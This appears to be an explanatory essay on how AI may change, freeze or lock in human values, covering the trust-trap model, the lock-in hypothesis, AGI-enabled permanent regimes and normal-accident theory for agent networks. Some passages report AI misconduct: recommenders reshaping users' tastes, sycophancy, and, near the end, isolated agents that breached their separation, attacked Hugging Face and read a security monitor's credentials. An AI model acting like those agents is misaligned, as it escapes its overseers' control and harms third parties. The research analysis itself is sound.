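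Nguyen acknowledges that many people choose to be captured. They buy a Fitbit because they expect the step count to make them walk more, and it does. Clear measures also make it easier to explain decisions and hold officials to account. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Nguyen says that capture can also happen when people are near a technology that offers a simplified value. AI systems may cause capture more often as they score people's sleep, writing and friendships. But language models could also reduce the problem, because a person who wants to feel less clumsy can tell one her goal and discuss how she feels, with no number involved. Which effect is larger will probably depend on what the systems' developers choose to reward.

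### How AI can change what people want

AI systems can change what people want without giving them a metric to pursue. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticise the common assumption that people have fixed preferences which an AI system only has to discover, and review decades of research that suggests otherwise. After a difficult choice, people often come to like the option they chose more and the one they rejected less. They view a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor describes it by its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the odds are the same. People also want things at several levels at once, from passing urges through practical goals and their sense of who they are to lasting values. A service that learns only from clicks will mostly learn about passing urges.

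Such a service can also gain by changing its users. Suppose a video site trains its recommendation system to maximise clicks over a year. Viewers with broad tastes click on 40% of its recommendations, and devoted fans of one genre click on 70%. If trial and error reveals that certain sequences of videos turn the first kind of viewer into the second, the system will recommend those sequences, even though nobody at the company asked it to change anyone's tastes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites work by Carroll and colleagues that formalises this incentive.

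The same paper cites experiments in which language models changed people's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted their views on a policy issue. Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate people online after giving it basic facts about them, and it was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

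The conspiracy result shows that influence can also help people correct mistakes. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools, parents and public health campaigns change what people want too, often with good reason. They propose that AI developers should govern how their systems affect people's preferences over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection and not be manipulated. This would be better than maximising clicks, but somebody would have to judge which changes people would endorse. If AI companies made that judgement for hundreds of millions of users, they would have a kind of power that few governments have had.

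### A person who changes and an assistant that remembers

AI can also influence people by keeping their views from changing. Developers usually train language models on ratings from people who compare the models' answers. The ratings reflect what those people thought at the time and do not change when society does. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that this is the wrong way to train a model meant to propose new scientific ideas, because it favours answers that fit what the raters already believe.

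A personal assistant with a memory can keep learning about its user, but its picture of her will always be somewhat out of date. Suppose a woman has put her career first for ten years. Her assistant fills her diary with meetings and drafts polite refusals to family invitations, as she has wanted. Then her father falls ill, and she gradually comes to want more time with him. The assistant's suggestions still reflect her old priorities, and each one makes it slightly easier to carry on as before.

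Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of this situation. The user's values are $V$. The conditions she lives in favour certain values, $E$, and she learns from experience, closing a fraction $w$ of the gap between $V$ and $E$ at each step of time. Her assistant has a picture of her values, $M$, and its influence pulls her towards that picture with strength $a$. The assistant also updates the picture at rate $l$ as it observes her. Without the effects of friends and random exploration, which the full model includes, this gives

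$$\frac{dV}{dt} = w(E-V) + a(M-V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = l(V-M)$$

If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the user and the picture eventually change at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The picture changes at speed $l(V-M)$, which must therefore equal $v$, so it trails the user by $v/l$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $v = w(E-V) - av/l$, and therefore

$$E - V = \frac{a+l}{l\,w}\,v$$

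With the paper's default settings ($l = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$ and a drift of 0.002 per step), the lags are as follows.

| Strength of the assistant's pull, $a$ | User's distance behind conditions | The same lag in steps | Assistant's distance behind the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 0.02 |

A user's values suit the conditions of 20 steps ago if she has no influential assistant, and those of 120 steps ago if she has a very influential one. The paper's measure of well-being, which is 1 when a user's values fit her conditions perfectly, falls from 0.997 in the first case to 0.89 in the second. So when conditions change this slowly, a sixfold increase in the lag lowers her well-being by about a tenth. The lag grows in proportion to the speed of change, and the loss of well-being grows faster than the lag.

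The last column explains what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. In the model, people decide how much to use an assistant by how well it seems to understand them, and it understands the third user as well as it does the first. With the default settings, both would use it about 99.8% of the time. The third user is far out of step with her circumstances, but she has no reason to suspect this because her assistant agrees with her. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, makes the trap harder to escape. It can hide that the assistant's picture of her is out of date, so she keeps using the assistant even when the gap is wide.

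The lag also grows if people learn about the world through the assistant. Suppose half of what the user perceives comes directly from her circumstances, and half from an assistant that presents the world in a way that fits its old picture of her. With $a = 0.1$, her lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18, because she learns half as fast and the assistant now also influences her through what she perceives. If the woman in the example had relied on her assistant to summarise her family's messages, she might have taken longer to realise how ill her father was.

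Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady drift, users do worse the stronger the pull, so any fixed strength above zero leaves them worse off than no pull. This follows fairly directly from how they set up the model. The assistant's picture of its user always lags further behind conditions than she does, so under steady drift it can never handle a task better than she would herself. A real assistant can know things its user does not, and the experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that an AI can move people away from their old beliefs as well as hold them there. Tomašev and colleagues call $a$ "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this use may not be standard and that $a$ could be seen as a type of influence. The theorem is not evidence that people do worse with AI that understands them well.

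The formula also requires conditions to keep moving in one direction. In the simulations, conditions move randomly by default, so they sometimes move back to match a user who has fallen behind.

### Sudden changes and faster updating

Some changes are too sudden to count as drift. A war or a new technology, for example, can alter within months what people need from one another. Tomašev and colleagues simulated such shocks in a population of users, each with an assistant. They moved the best-fitting values by 0.8 and counted the steps until average well-being returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the assistants' pull ($a$) was stronger, and much longer when $a$ was above 0.25 and the assistants also updated slowly ($l$ below 0.1).

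A smaller experiment followed two populations to step 150, with conditions shifting by 1.5 at step 30. With $a = 0.1$, people became very poorly matched to the new conditions but recovered quickly. With $a = 0.5$, they stayed poorly matched and kept using their assistants heavily throughout.

The paper's equations imply that these people would eventually recover, although the paper describes them as trapped. Solving the two equations above with $l = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$ shows that 120 steps after a shock, a user with $a = 0.5$ still has about 37% of the gap to close, compared with 6% for a user with $a = 0.1$. A delay can still do permanent harm if a society has to act before a deadline. But nobody can say whether such a delay would last months or decades, because the model's steps do not correspond to any length of time and nobody has measured $a$ for a real assistant.

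The simplest remedy is for the assistant to update its picture of the user faster. If $l$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while $a$ stays at 0.5, the lag falls from 0.24 to 0.08, the same as if the assistant had a fifth of the influence. If the assistant updated instantly, its influence would cause no lag. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in practice, rapid updating could make behaviour swing back and forth. For example, an assistant that rewrote its picture of a man after one angry evening might help him send a resignation letter he would regret the next morning.

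They also simulated an assistant that reduces its influence when its user's values don't suit her conditions and restores it once they do. This works better than constant influence, but unless the assistant also updates faster, its outdated picture pulls her back as soon as its influence returns. The assistant also needs to know how far her values are from the ones that would suit her conditions. Nobody can measure that directly, so developers would have to use a proxy, as the paper acknowledges, and the proxy could fail in the ways Goodhart's law predicts.

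A fixed set of principles can keep people's values from fully adapting to their circumstances, even if the assistant updates quickly. Several companies train their AIs to follow a written set of values, and one extension of the model adds a pull towards such principles. For example, two communities might have circumstances that suit opposite values, +1 and −1, while a company's principles sit at 0. If the principles pull people as strongly as their own experience does, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5, and stay there for as long as the company keeps its principles. Friends and social media can draw communities together in the same way without AI.

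People's values also affect the conditions other people live in. In another extension, institutions gradually adjust to what people currently want, so when people change slowly, their institutions do too. If institutions respond as quickly as people learn and assistants have no influence, the whole society changes at half the speed it otherwise would. When $a = 0.5$, it changes at a seventh of that speed. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

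### Who decides what people should adapt to

The model's main weakness is that it assumes that conditions determine which values are best, so anyone with different values is maladapted and scores lower. In Liverpool in 1780, many people made money from the slave trade, and a merchant who refused to invest in it could lose income and friends. Under the model, he would be failing to adapt. Moral reformers often begin with values that fit their society badly, and many of them would say their society needed to change.

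Tomašev and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations. Their model cannot distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights, and they note that anchoring people to their earlier values might protect them from some harmful changes. If a government spent a year turning the public against a minority, assistants that remembered people's views from the year before could slow that shift.

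The remedies would be worse for dissenters than the paper suggests. An assistant that reduced its influence whenever its user was out of step with prevailing conditions would stop supporting a dissident's values because they were unpopular. It would also quickly adopt any doubts she began to have, so in a dictatorship it would help people conform.

Much of the argument still holds if $E$ instead represents the values a person's own experience and reasoning would lead her to. The lag then measures how far her assistant keeps her values behind those she would otherwise have reached. A Liverpool merchant who met former slaves and began to doubt the slave trade would be moving towards $E$, and an assistant that kept offering him shares in slave ships would be holding him back. This version is morally more attractive but even harder to test, since nobody can observe what a person would have believed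 without the assistant.

Tomašev and colleagues also keep the same people in the simulation throughout. Real societies change partly because older people die and younger people grow up in different conditions. A teenager's first assistant has no old information about her, so the lag may be smaller across generations than within one person's life. The lag could still be large if her assistant came with fixed principles or outdated general training.

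### When people's own opinions come back as advice

An assistant could also keep a whole population's views from changing by collecting people's opinions and repeating them as if they were independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this already happens to some extent, because people tell language models what they think, companies train new models on what people said, and the new models repeat these opinions to everyone.

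In their model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement with some random error. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs, giving each a weight of $\lambda_1$, and announces the result. Each person then combines her own measurements with the announcement, which she gives a weight of $\lambda_2$. She treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes her belief from the previous round. In the next round, the AI treats her new belief as independent evidence too, so they both count the same evidence repeatedly.

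With $N$ agents in total, including the AI, the group locks in a false belief if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which the weight of old evidence changes each time it goes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 2, so the weight of old evidence doubles on every trip. New measurements arrive at a constant rate, so they soon count for almost nothing by comparison. If the AI's weight on each person falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the product is 0.5. Repeated evidence then fades, and the group's estimate converges on the truth. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with the product at 1.1, and the group settled on a false value every time. At 0.9, the group converged towards the truth.

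A large population does not automatically meet the condition. With 100 people, both weights only have to be slightly above 0.1, but people trust a summary of millions of strangers less than their trust in each stranger would imply, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. The condition is much harder to meet for one person with her own assistant, because the two weights then have to multiply to more than 1, so at least one of the two must trust the other's judgement more than its own. Assistants that learn from only one user might therefore reduce this danger while increasing the lag in the DeepMind model.

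In the theorem, "false" means only that the group's belief is not exactly right. The belief that 100 people lock in might still be nearly right, because independent errors mostly cancel out in an average. The more serious problem is that later evidence can no longer change it. If the quantity itself changed, for example because a safe level of debt became dangerous, people would measure the change and still not believe it.

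Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with language models. A hundred copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and another copy played an expert who could see all their opinions. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted the expert and revised their views. On all four topics, opinions became less varied and settled near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. After 200 rounds on one topic, opinions that had started in two opposing groups were almost identical.

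This is weak evidence about real people. The researchers told the simulated people to consult the expert and told them how much to trust it, and one model played every part. The simulated people also received no news from outside. A real person who keeps hearing that population decline is good might start to doubt it when her village school closes.

### Conversations after new model releases

Qiu and colleagues looked for the same feedback in WildChat. This dataset contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. If models repeat people's opinions back to them, the variety of ideas in people's messages should fall, and the trend should turn downward when a newer version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one.

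The researchers used a language model to list the concepts in the conversations, then arranged more than five million of them in a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches and general topics nearer the trunk. The more varied a set of messages is, the farther apart two randomly chosen concepts from it tend to be on the tree. The researchers focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

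Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved different kinds of work to different models, but acknowledge that this would not explain a large gap in moral and political concepts.

The version changes gave more consistent results. The website replaced one version with another on three dates in the data, and by the main measure of variety, the trend turned downward at all three. Other measures mostly agreed for two of the changes, but several showed no clear effect for the third, a GPT-3.5 update. Other influences on people's conversations usually change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a release suggests that the release contributed to it.

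It does not show that the new version was repeating users' opinions. People might ask a new version about different things because it is better at some tasks, worse at others, or refuses different requests. Unrelated events around the same date could also change the trend. To rule out some of these explanations, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for language, time and other differences. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

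The study also measured what people wrote to a chatbot, which can differ from what they believe. A woman who uses ChatGPT mostly for tax questions may have the same range of moral views as before and discuss them with her sister. Even if people's ideas became less varied, that would be at most an early sign of lock-in, since varied opinions can return.

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage, and research on the older question of whether recommendation systems trap people among opinions like their own gives another reason for caution. Some experiments have found that they do, others have found the opposite, and reviews have not reached a firm conclusion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials on their own users, and that other researchers could run them with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such a trial could give some users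 a model trained on recent conversations and others one trained on older data, then several months later ask both groups about their opinions. It should also give both groups new evidence against a view they hold, because a population that agrees about something can still change its mind if it responds to evidence.

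## How a set of values or a regime could be made permanent

Values can become fixed without anyone intending it, as when AI assistants keep presenting people with their own old priorities. Rulers have also tried to fix values on purpose, but none has yet made them permanent. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558, after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics.

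Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove almost everything that has kept regimes from lasting. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that a dominant institution with AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years, but they say little about how likely this is.

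Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what a well-informed observer could predict. A feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was seriously uncertain before some moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. Change doesn't have to be impossible, because a ruler who could change the laws but never will is just as much of an obstacle to everyone else. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a related idea in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He looks for events that could easily have gone otherwise and that predictably make the future better or worse for much of the time that civilisation lasts. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its form of government might change many times, but which of the two had won could still matter thousands of years later.

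### What has ended regimes so far

Regimes usually face several dangers at once. Suppose a leader's death, disloyal successors, a gradual change of beliefs, rebellion and foreign rivals each have a 2% chance of ending a regime in any year. The regime would last about ten years on average. If AI removed four of these dangers, the average would rise only to 50 years. To last a million years on average, a regime would have to reduce the combined risk from all dangers to about one in a million a year.

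Ageing may limit dictators' time in power less than it seems to. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in some other way first. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession did more than anything else to change the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, since a party can outlive its leader and change its ideology after he dies. AI could remove the limit set by ageing by speeding up medical research until doctors can stop it. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had trained an AGI to imitate his personality closely. The imitation could have outlived him, and copies of it could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army.

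Mary I of England could not have left any document that would make her successor, Elizabeth I, share her religion. Laws and scriptures record only a little of what their writers thought, so later readers have to guess how to apply them to new problems. A regime with AGI could store its goals in an AI that had discussed them at length with the regime's founders, and consult that AI about each new case. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution.

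Digital copies can stay exact for a very long time, because computers can compare them and replace any that differ from the majority. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its founding AI, and each copy of a given binary digit has a 1% chance of changing between checks. There is about a 0.03% chance that at least two of the three will be wrong. With nine copies, the chance that a majority is wrong falls to about one in 80 million. The copies have to fail independently, so the regime would keep them in different parts of the world, where one earthquake could not destroy them all. But any mistake the founders built into the AI would be in every copy, so comparing the copies would not reveal it.

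An AI system that governs has to learn about the world, and learning might change its values, so keeping exact copies of it would not be enough to make a regime permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could start fresh copies of the original system for every hard case, explain the case to each in a different way, and have them debate it. Copies that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. If some argument regularly changed the copies' views, the regime could train weaker systems to recognise it and keep it from other copies, even if the argument was sound. At the extreme, the regime could halt philosophical and technological progress so that no case arose that the founders had not considered.

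Human beliefs also change as new generations replace old ones. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to watch citizens he had designed to support him. Even a free society could lose much of its moral progress if each generation made sure the next one agreed with it.

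A regime could use AI to replace soldiers and police who might side with a rebellion, and could also assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching everyone would cost nearly $90,000 per person a year, or about $700 trillion in total, roughly seven times world output that year. But they report that the price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the total to about 7% of world output. They also doubt that a dominant regime would need to watch everyone so closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space.

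Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because it lost a war. Rivals can also undermine a regime peacefully. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no neighbours to invade it or to make it look bad. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a Forethought note from January 2026 that its author calls work in progress, raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become such a government in practice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says the major powers might also create one by agreement, to manage rapid technological change and avoid racing one another.

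Several powers could last side by side if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, if distance makes other star systems very hard to conquer. Whoever settled a system first could then keep it indefinitely, so the rules for sharing out star systems would have permanent effects.

New inventions have upset regimes too. Farming favoured hierarchies, and printing helped spread Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues expect such upheavals to end when there is nothing important left to invent, or sooner if one group is so far ahead that no invention could help its opponents catch up.

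### How a temporary hold on power could become permanent

A regime would not need all of this from the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to keep power for ten years. It uses those years to make itself very likely to last another 20, uses those 20 to do the same for the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in every period, it would almost certainly fall eventually. But if that chance started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling. The decisive moment could therefore come well before the technology for a permanent regime exists.

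Leaders who end up making a regime permanent might start with modest aims. If AGI made wars and shifts of power happen much faster, even a leader who wanted only to survive and stay in office for a normal lifetime would have to make society far more stable than it is now. Finnveden and colleagues point out that extending this stability might then take little extra effort, because the regime would already have done most of what was needed.

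Governments could also bind themselves by agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes treaties under which two countries restrict their automated armies to permitted actions, in a way that each can verify. Such treaties could prevent wars that start because neither side trusts the other's promises, but they could also stay in force after both sides regret them. Individuals might bind themselves too. A religious believer could use advances in neuroscience to make his own faith, and his children's, almost impossible to change.

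### What exists now

Only a few parts of such a regime exist. Governments already use AI for video surveillance, including facial recognition by Chinese police. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that researchers are testing AI for lie detection. Anyone with a trained AI model's files can copy them exactly, so storing the model is not an obstacle.

The missing parts are much harder. Nobody has AI that can run an army and a civil service without human help, a reliable way to verify what another country's AI will do, or a cure for ageing. Developers also cannot yet make sure that an advanced AI system has the goals they intended. Finnveden and colleagues concede this, but argue that a permanent regime would need to solve only an easier version of the problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and a regime without rivals could use very slow and expensive checks.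 If even this version proved too hard, they expect that misaligned AI would probably end up in power, so ordinary politics would not continue then either.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future might be, mostly through routes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He presents this as his own view, without deriving it. Forethought published his essay along with *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and *AGI and Lock-in*, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

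### Why fixing good values would still be dangerous

People might welcome a permanent regime if they liked its values. MacAskill notes that leaving values open to change can even seem reckless, because fascists might take over later. But people who wanted to make good values permanent would first have to know which of their values were good.

*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) argues that present-day Western societies are probably doing something terrible without realising it, as nearly every earlier society did. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, and he thinks it would be naive to assume that his generation is the first to get everything right.

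His other argument, which does not depend on history, is that a society could be badly wrong about many things, including animals, prisons, poverty and its duties to later generations. On many of these questions it could go wrong in either direction, for example by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. Someone who is 95% sure of being right on each of 15 independent questions should be only about 46% sure of being right on all of them, because $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$.

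Moral beliefs are not independent, since people often hold several of them for the same reason. If all 15 were either right together or wrong together, there would be a 95% chance of no mistakes and a 5% chance that every belief was wrong. Williams also assumes that moral facts exist. Someone who doubts this could instead ask how likely people are to later regret at least one of their 15 views. That seems very likely, given how much opinion has changed over the past two centuries.

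A committee choosing values to make permanent could leave out every value it felt unsure about and still lock in a grave mistake, because its worst mistakes might be among the values it never thought to question. A committee in ancient Rome, for example, probably would not have debated whether to allow slavery.

In 1861, hoping to avoid a civil war, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented later amendments on the matter. Too few states ratified it, and the country abolished slavery in 1865. Even if the states had ratified it, people could have defied it or fought a war over it. They would have had much less chance of success if loyal AI systems had enforced it.

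### Whether a regime could really last

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his argument and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Karnofsky had referred to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That paper supplies much of the missing detail, though its argument is still about machines that nobody has built.

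A stored goal may also be unclear in situations that the regime's founders never imagined. An AI system whose goal is to preserve democracy might have to decide whether a million copies of one digital person should get a million votes. Fresh copies of the founding AI could all agree on an answer that would have horrified the founders. Would-be founders therefore have good reason to doubt that they would get what they wanted. But a regime that permanently enforced a misreading of its goals would be as hard to change as one that enforced them correctly.

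Rivals and unforeseen shocks are a more serious problem for the argument. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, but do not show that one will arise. They are most uncertain about its security against hacking, which might cause worldwide damage if power were very centralised. The regime's precautions could add to this danger. Identical copies protect against local accidents, but an attack that worked on one copy might work on all.

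In reply to the point that history has always been turbulent, MacAskill compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past turbulence does not guarantee future turbulence, but it gives no reason to think that history is about to settle.

Lock-in could do great harm without lasting for millions of years. If a regime kept its total risk of ending to 1 in 300 each year, it would last 300 years on average, and about ten generations would live under it without being able to correct its mistakes. It could do this with far less perfect technology than *AGI and Lock-in* considers. The doubts about hacking and unforeseen shocks are good reasons to distrust predictions about trillions of years, but much weaker reasons to dismiss the possibility of a regime lasting centuries.

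### Which rules should be hard to change

Making some rules hard to change helps people correct mistakes. If a bare majority in parliament could abolish elections, the country would be more flexible at first, but a single vote could leave it much less able to change course. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except changes that come from a few sources people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later.

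Rules that guarantee elections, free speech and independent courts protect the means of finding and fixing mistakes in other laws. The Corwin Amendment would instead have protected a single policy on slavery. Williams makes a similar complaint about the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned alcohol nationwide. Congress could have proposed an amendment that only gave it the power to ban alcohol by ordinary law. Later legislators who had seen the results of the ban could then have ended it with an ordinary majority, instead of the much larger majority that a new amendment required.

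A rule that all decisions must be democratic also has to say who can vote, so it can entrench the values of whoever wrote it even as it protects democracy. Most people writing such a rule in 1850 would have excluded women. People therefore need a way to revise even protective rules. Germany's constitution forbids amendments to its basic principles of human dignity and democracy, but its last article allows the German people to adopt a new constitution. The judges who interpret it also retire, and their successors may read it differently. If AI systems enforced a constitution, people could lose both of these ways to change it.

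### Proposals to postpone the final choice

Williams recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it. Governments could put similar clauses in AI-enforced treaties, so that each lapsed after 20 years unless both sides renewed it. He also wants societies to save money for moral emergencies, as they stockpile supplies for military ones. If Americans decided that eating meat was wrong, for example, half a million workers in meat processing would need other jobs, farmers would have to plant different crops, and a country deep in debt might put off the change.

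Competition makes it hard for a country to take its time deciding what it values, because if it spent 20 years doing so, it could lose to a rival that spent those years building weapons. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed separating deliberation from competition, so that what people decide depends less on who is winning in the meantime. AI systems would earn money for people and defend them while they took their time to work out what they wanted. People could then tell their AI systems how to use the influence the systems had gained.

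Christiano's proposal requires AI systems that reliably act for their users. It gives only limited protection against persuasion, because people learn from talking to others and can be misled in the same conversations. Competition sometimes forces people to give up bad ideas. A community that refuses to vaccinate its cattle will lose money and may reconsider. If its AI systems kept it rich whatever it believed, it could keep its mistaken belief for much longer.

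Rivals may find it easiest to agree on sharing power before they know who will win. Two countries with equal chances of leading in AI might promise to respect each other's interests, but a country already far ahead would have little reason to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore lists power-sharing agreements among the tasks people cannot leave for superintelligent AI to solve later. It also recommends that democratic countries divide data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain among themselves, so that no single country controls them all.

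Statements from 2026 focus more on what to preserve in the meantime. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill writes that companies are racing to build superintelligence although almost nobody has described a good future that could follow it. By "viatopia" he means a society that is well placed to reach a good future but has not yet chosen which one. Its risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views flourish in it, and many futures are still possible. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued that people know too little about the best future to aim straight for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could entrench errors nobody can yet see. He also said it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. In January 2026, Forethought published a piece on a global convention to govern the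 intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that could follow once AI does most research.

Someone would have to enforce a decision to wait before making any set of values permanent. If one country could lock in its values while the others were still deliberating, the others would need an institution strong enough to stop it, and an institution that strong could lock in values of its own. A coalition whose members kept their own armies and AI systems would be harder for one faction to capture, but its members could also break the agreement more easily. Governments could give the institution's powers an expiry date, but this would help only if someone outside the institution was still strong enough to enforce the date.

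## How accidents weaken the capacity to respond to the next one

Even a society that is free to change its laws and leaders needs trained people, money and public trust to carry out a change, and accidents use these up. An accident can destroy what people need to recover from it, as when a failed power grid cuts off the phones that repair crews rely on. Accidents can also happen before people have recovered from the last one. And people can react in ways that do more lasting harm than the accident did, for example by granting a government emergency powers that it never gives up.

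Damage to a society's capacity to respond can be hard to see. Suppose the AI system that orders a hospital's drugs fails for a week, and the pharmacists cope by working double shifts. No patient comes to harm and the hospital loses little money. But if a fifth of the pharmacists resign over the following months, the same failure a year later could be much worse.

### Why some systems have accidents however well people run them

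In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems with two features. One is complex interactions, which let small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, which lets a failure in one part spread to others before anyone can step in.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency water because they thought the reactor had too much, and part of the core melted.

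A system with only complex interactions or only tight coupling is easier to manage than one with both. A university has many complex interactions, but a lecturer who falls ill can usually teach the class the next week. A dam can fail very fast, but engineers understand most of the ways it might. Perrow thought that a system with both features needs two incompatible kinds of management. People on the spot need to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling leaves them no time to do so and requires them to follow strict procedures from the centre. Extra safety devices do not always help, because they add parts that can interact.

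Networks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, may have both features. Agents can use many kinds of software and send each other messages in ordinary language, so their designers cannot list in advance all the ways one might affect another. If 1,200 agents can all exchange messages, there are 719,400 pairs that could communicate.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had kept apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) attributes these estimates to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A safeguard that depends on the system it monitors can fail along with that system. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read credentials belonging to a tool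 that monitored the company's security, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

People can largely choose how tightly to couple their agents. An agent that drafts a report for someone to read the next morning leaves plenty of time to catch a mistake, while agents that pay each other or install software without review leave almost none. Companies could add delays, spending limits and human approval, but they would lose some of the speed that made agents attractive.

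Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that AI could increase the harm from accidents even if it makes fewer errors than people do. If ten hospitals run separate systems that each fail once a year, there are ten hospital failures a year. A shared AI system that fails only once every two years, but takes down 50 hospitals each time, causes an average of 25 a year.

Perrow's critics studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to be both complex and tightly coupled but have very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, spare staff and a culture in which junior people can halt an operation. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because researchers have no agreed measure of complexity or coupling and may call a system complex only after it has failed. The theory gives good reason to expect surprises from large networks of agents, but it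 cannot predict how often they will happen.

### When accidents come faster than recovery

The interval between accidents can matter as much as their size. Let $g$ be the gap between a society's present capacity to respond and its full capacity, so that 0 is full strength and 1 means that nothing is left. Suppose each accident adds 0.2 to the gap, which then closes at a rate of 0.5 a year, so that half of it is gone in about 1.4 years. If accidents come every $T$ years, a fraction $e^{-0.5T}$ of the gap remains when the next one strikes and adds another 0.2. The gap just after an accident therefore settles where $g = g\,e^{-0.5T} + 0.2$, which gives

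$$g = \frac{0.2}{1-e^{-0.5T}}$$

| Time between accidents | Gap just before an accident | Gap just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 1 year | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 0.90 |

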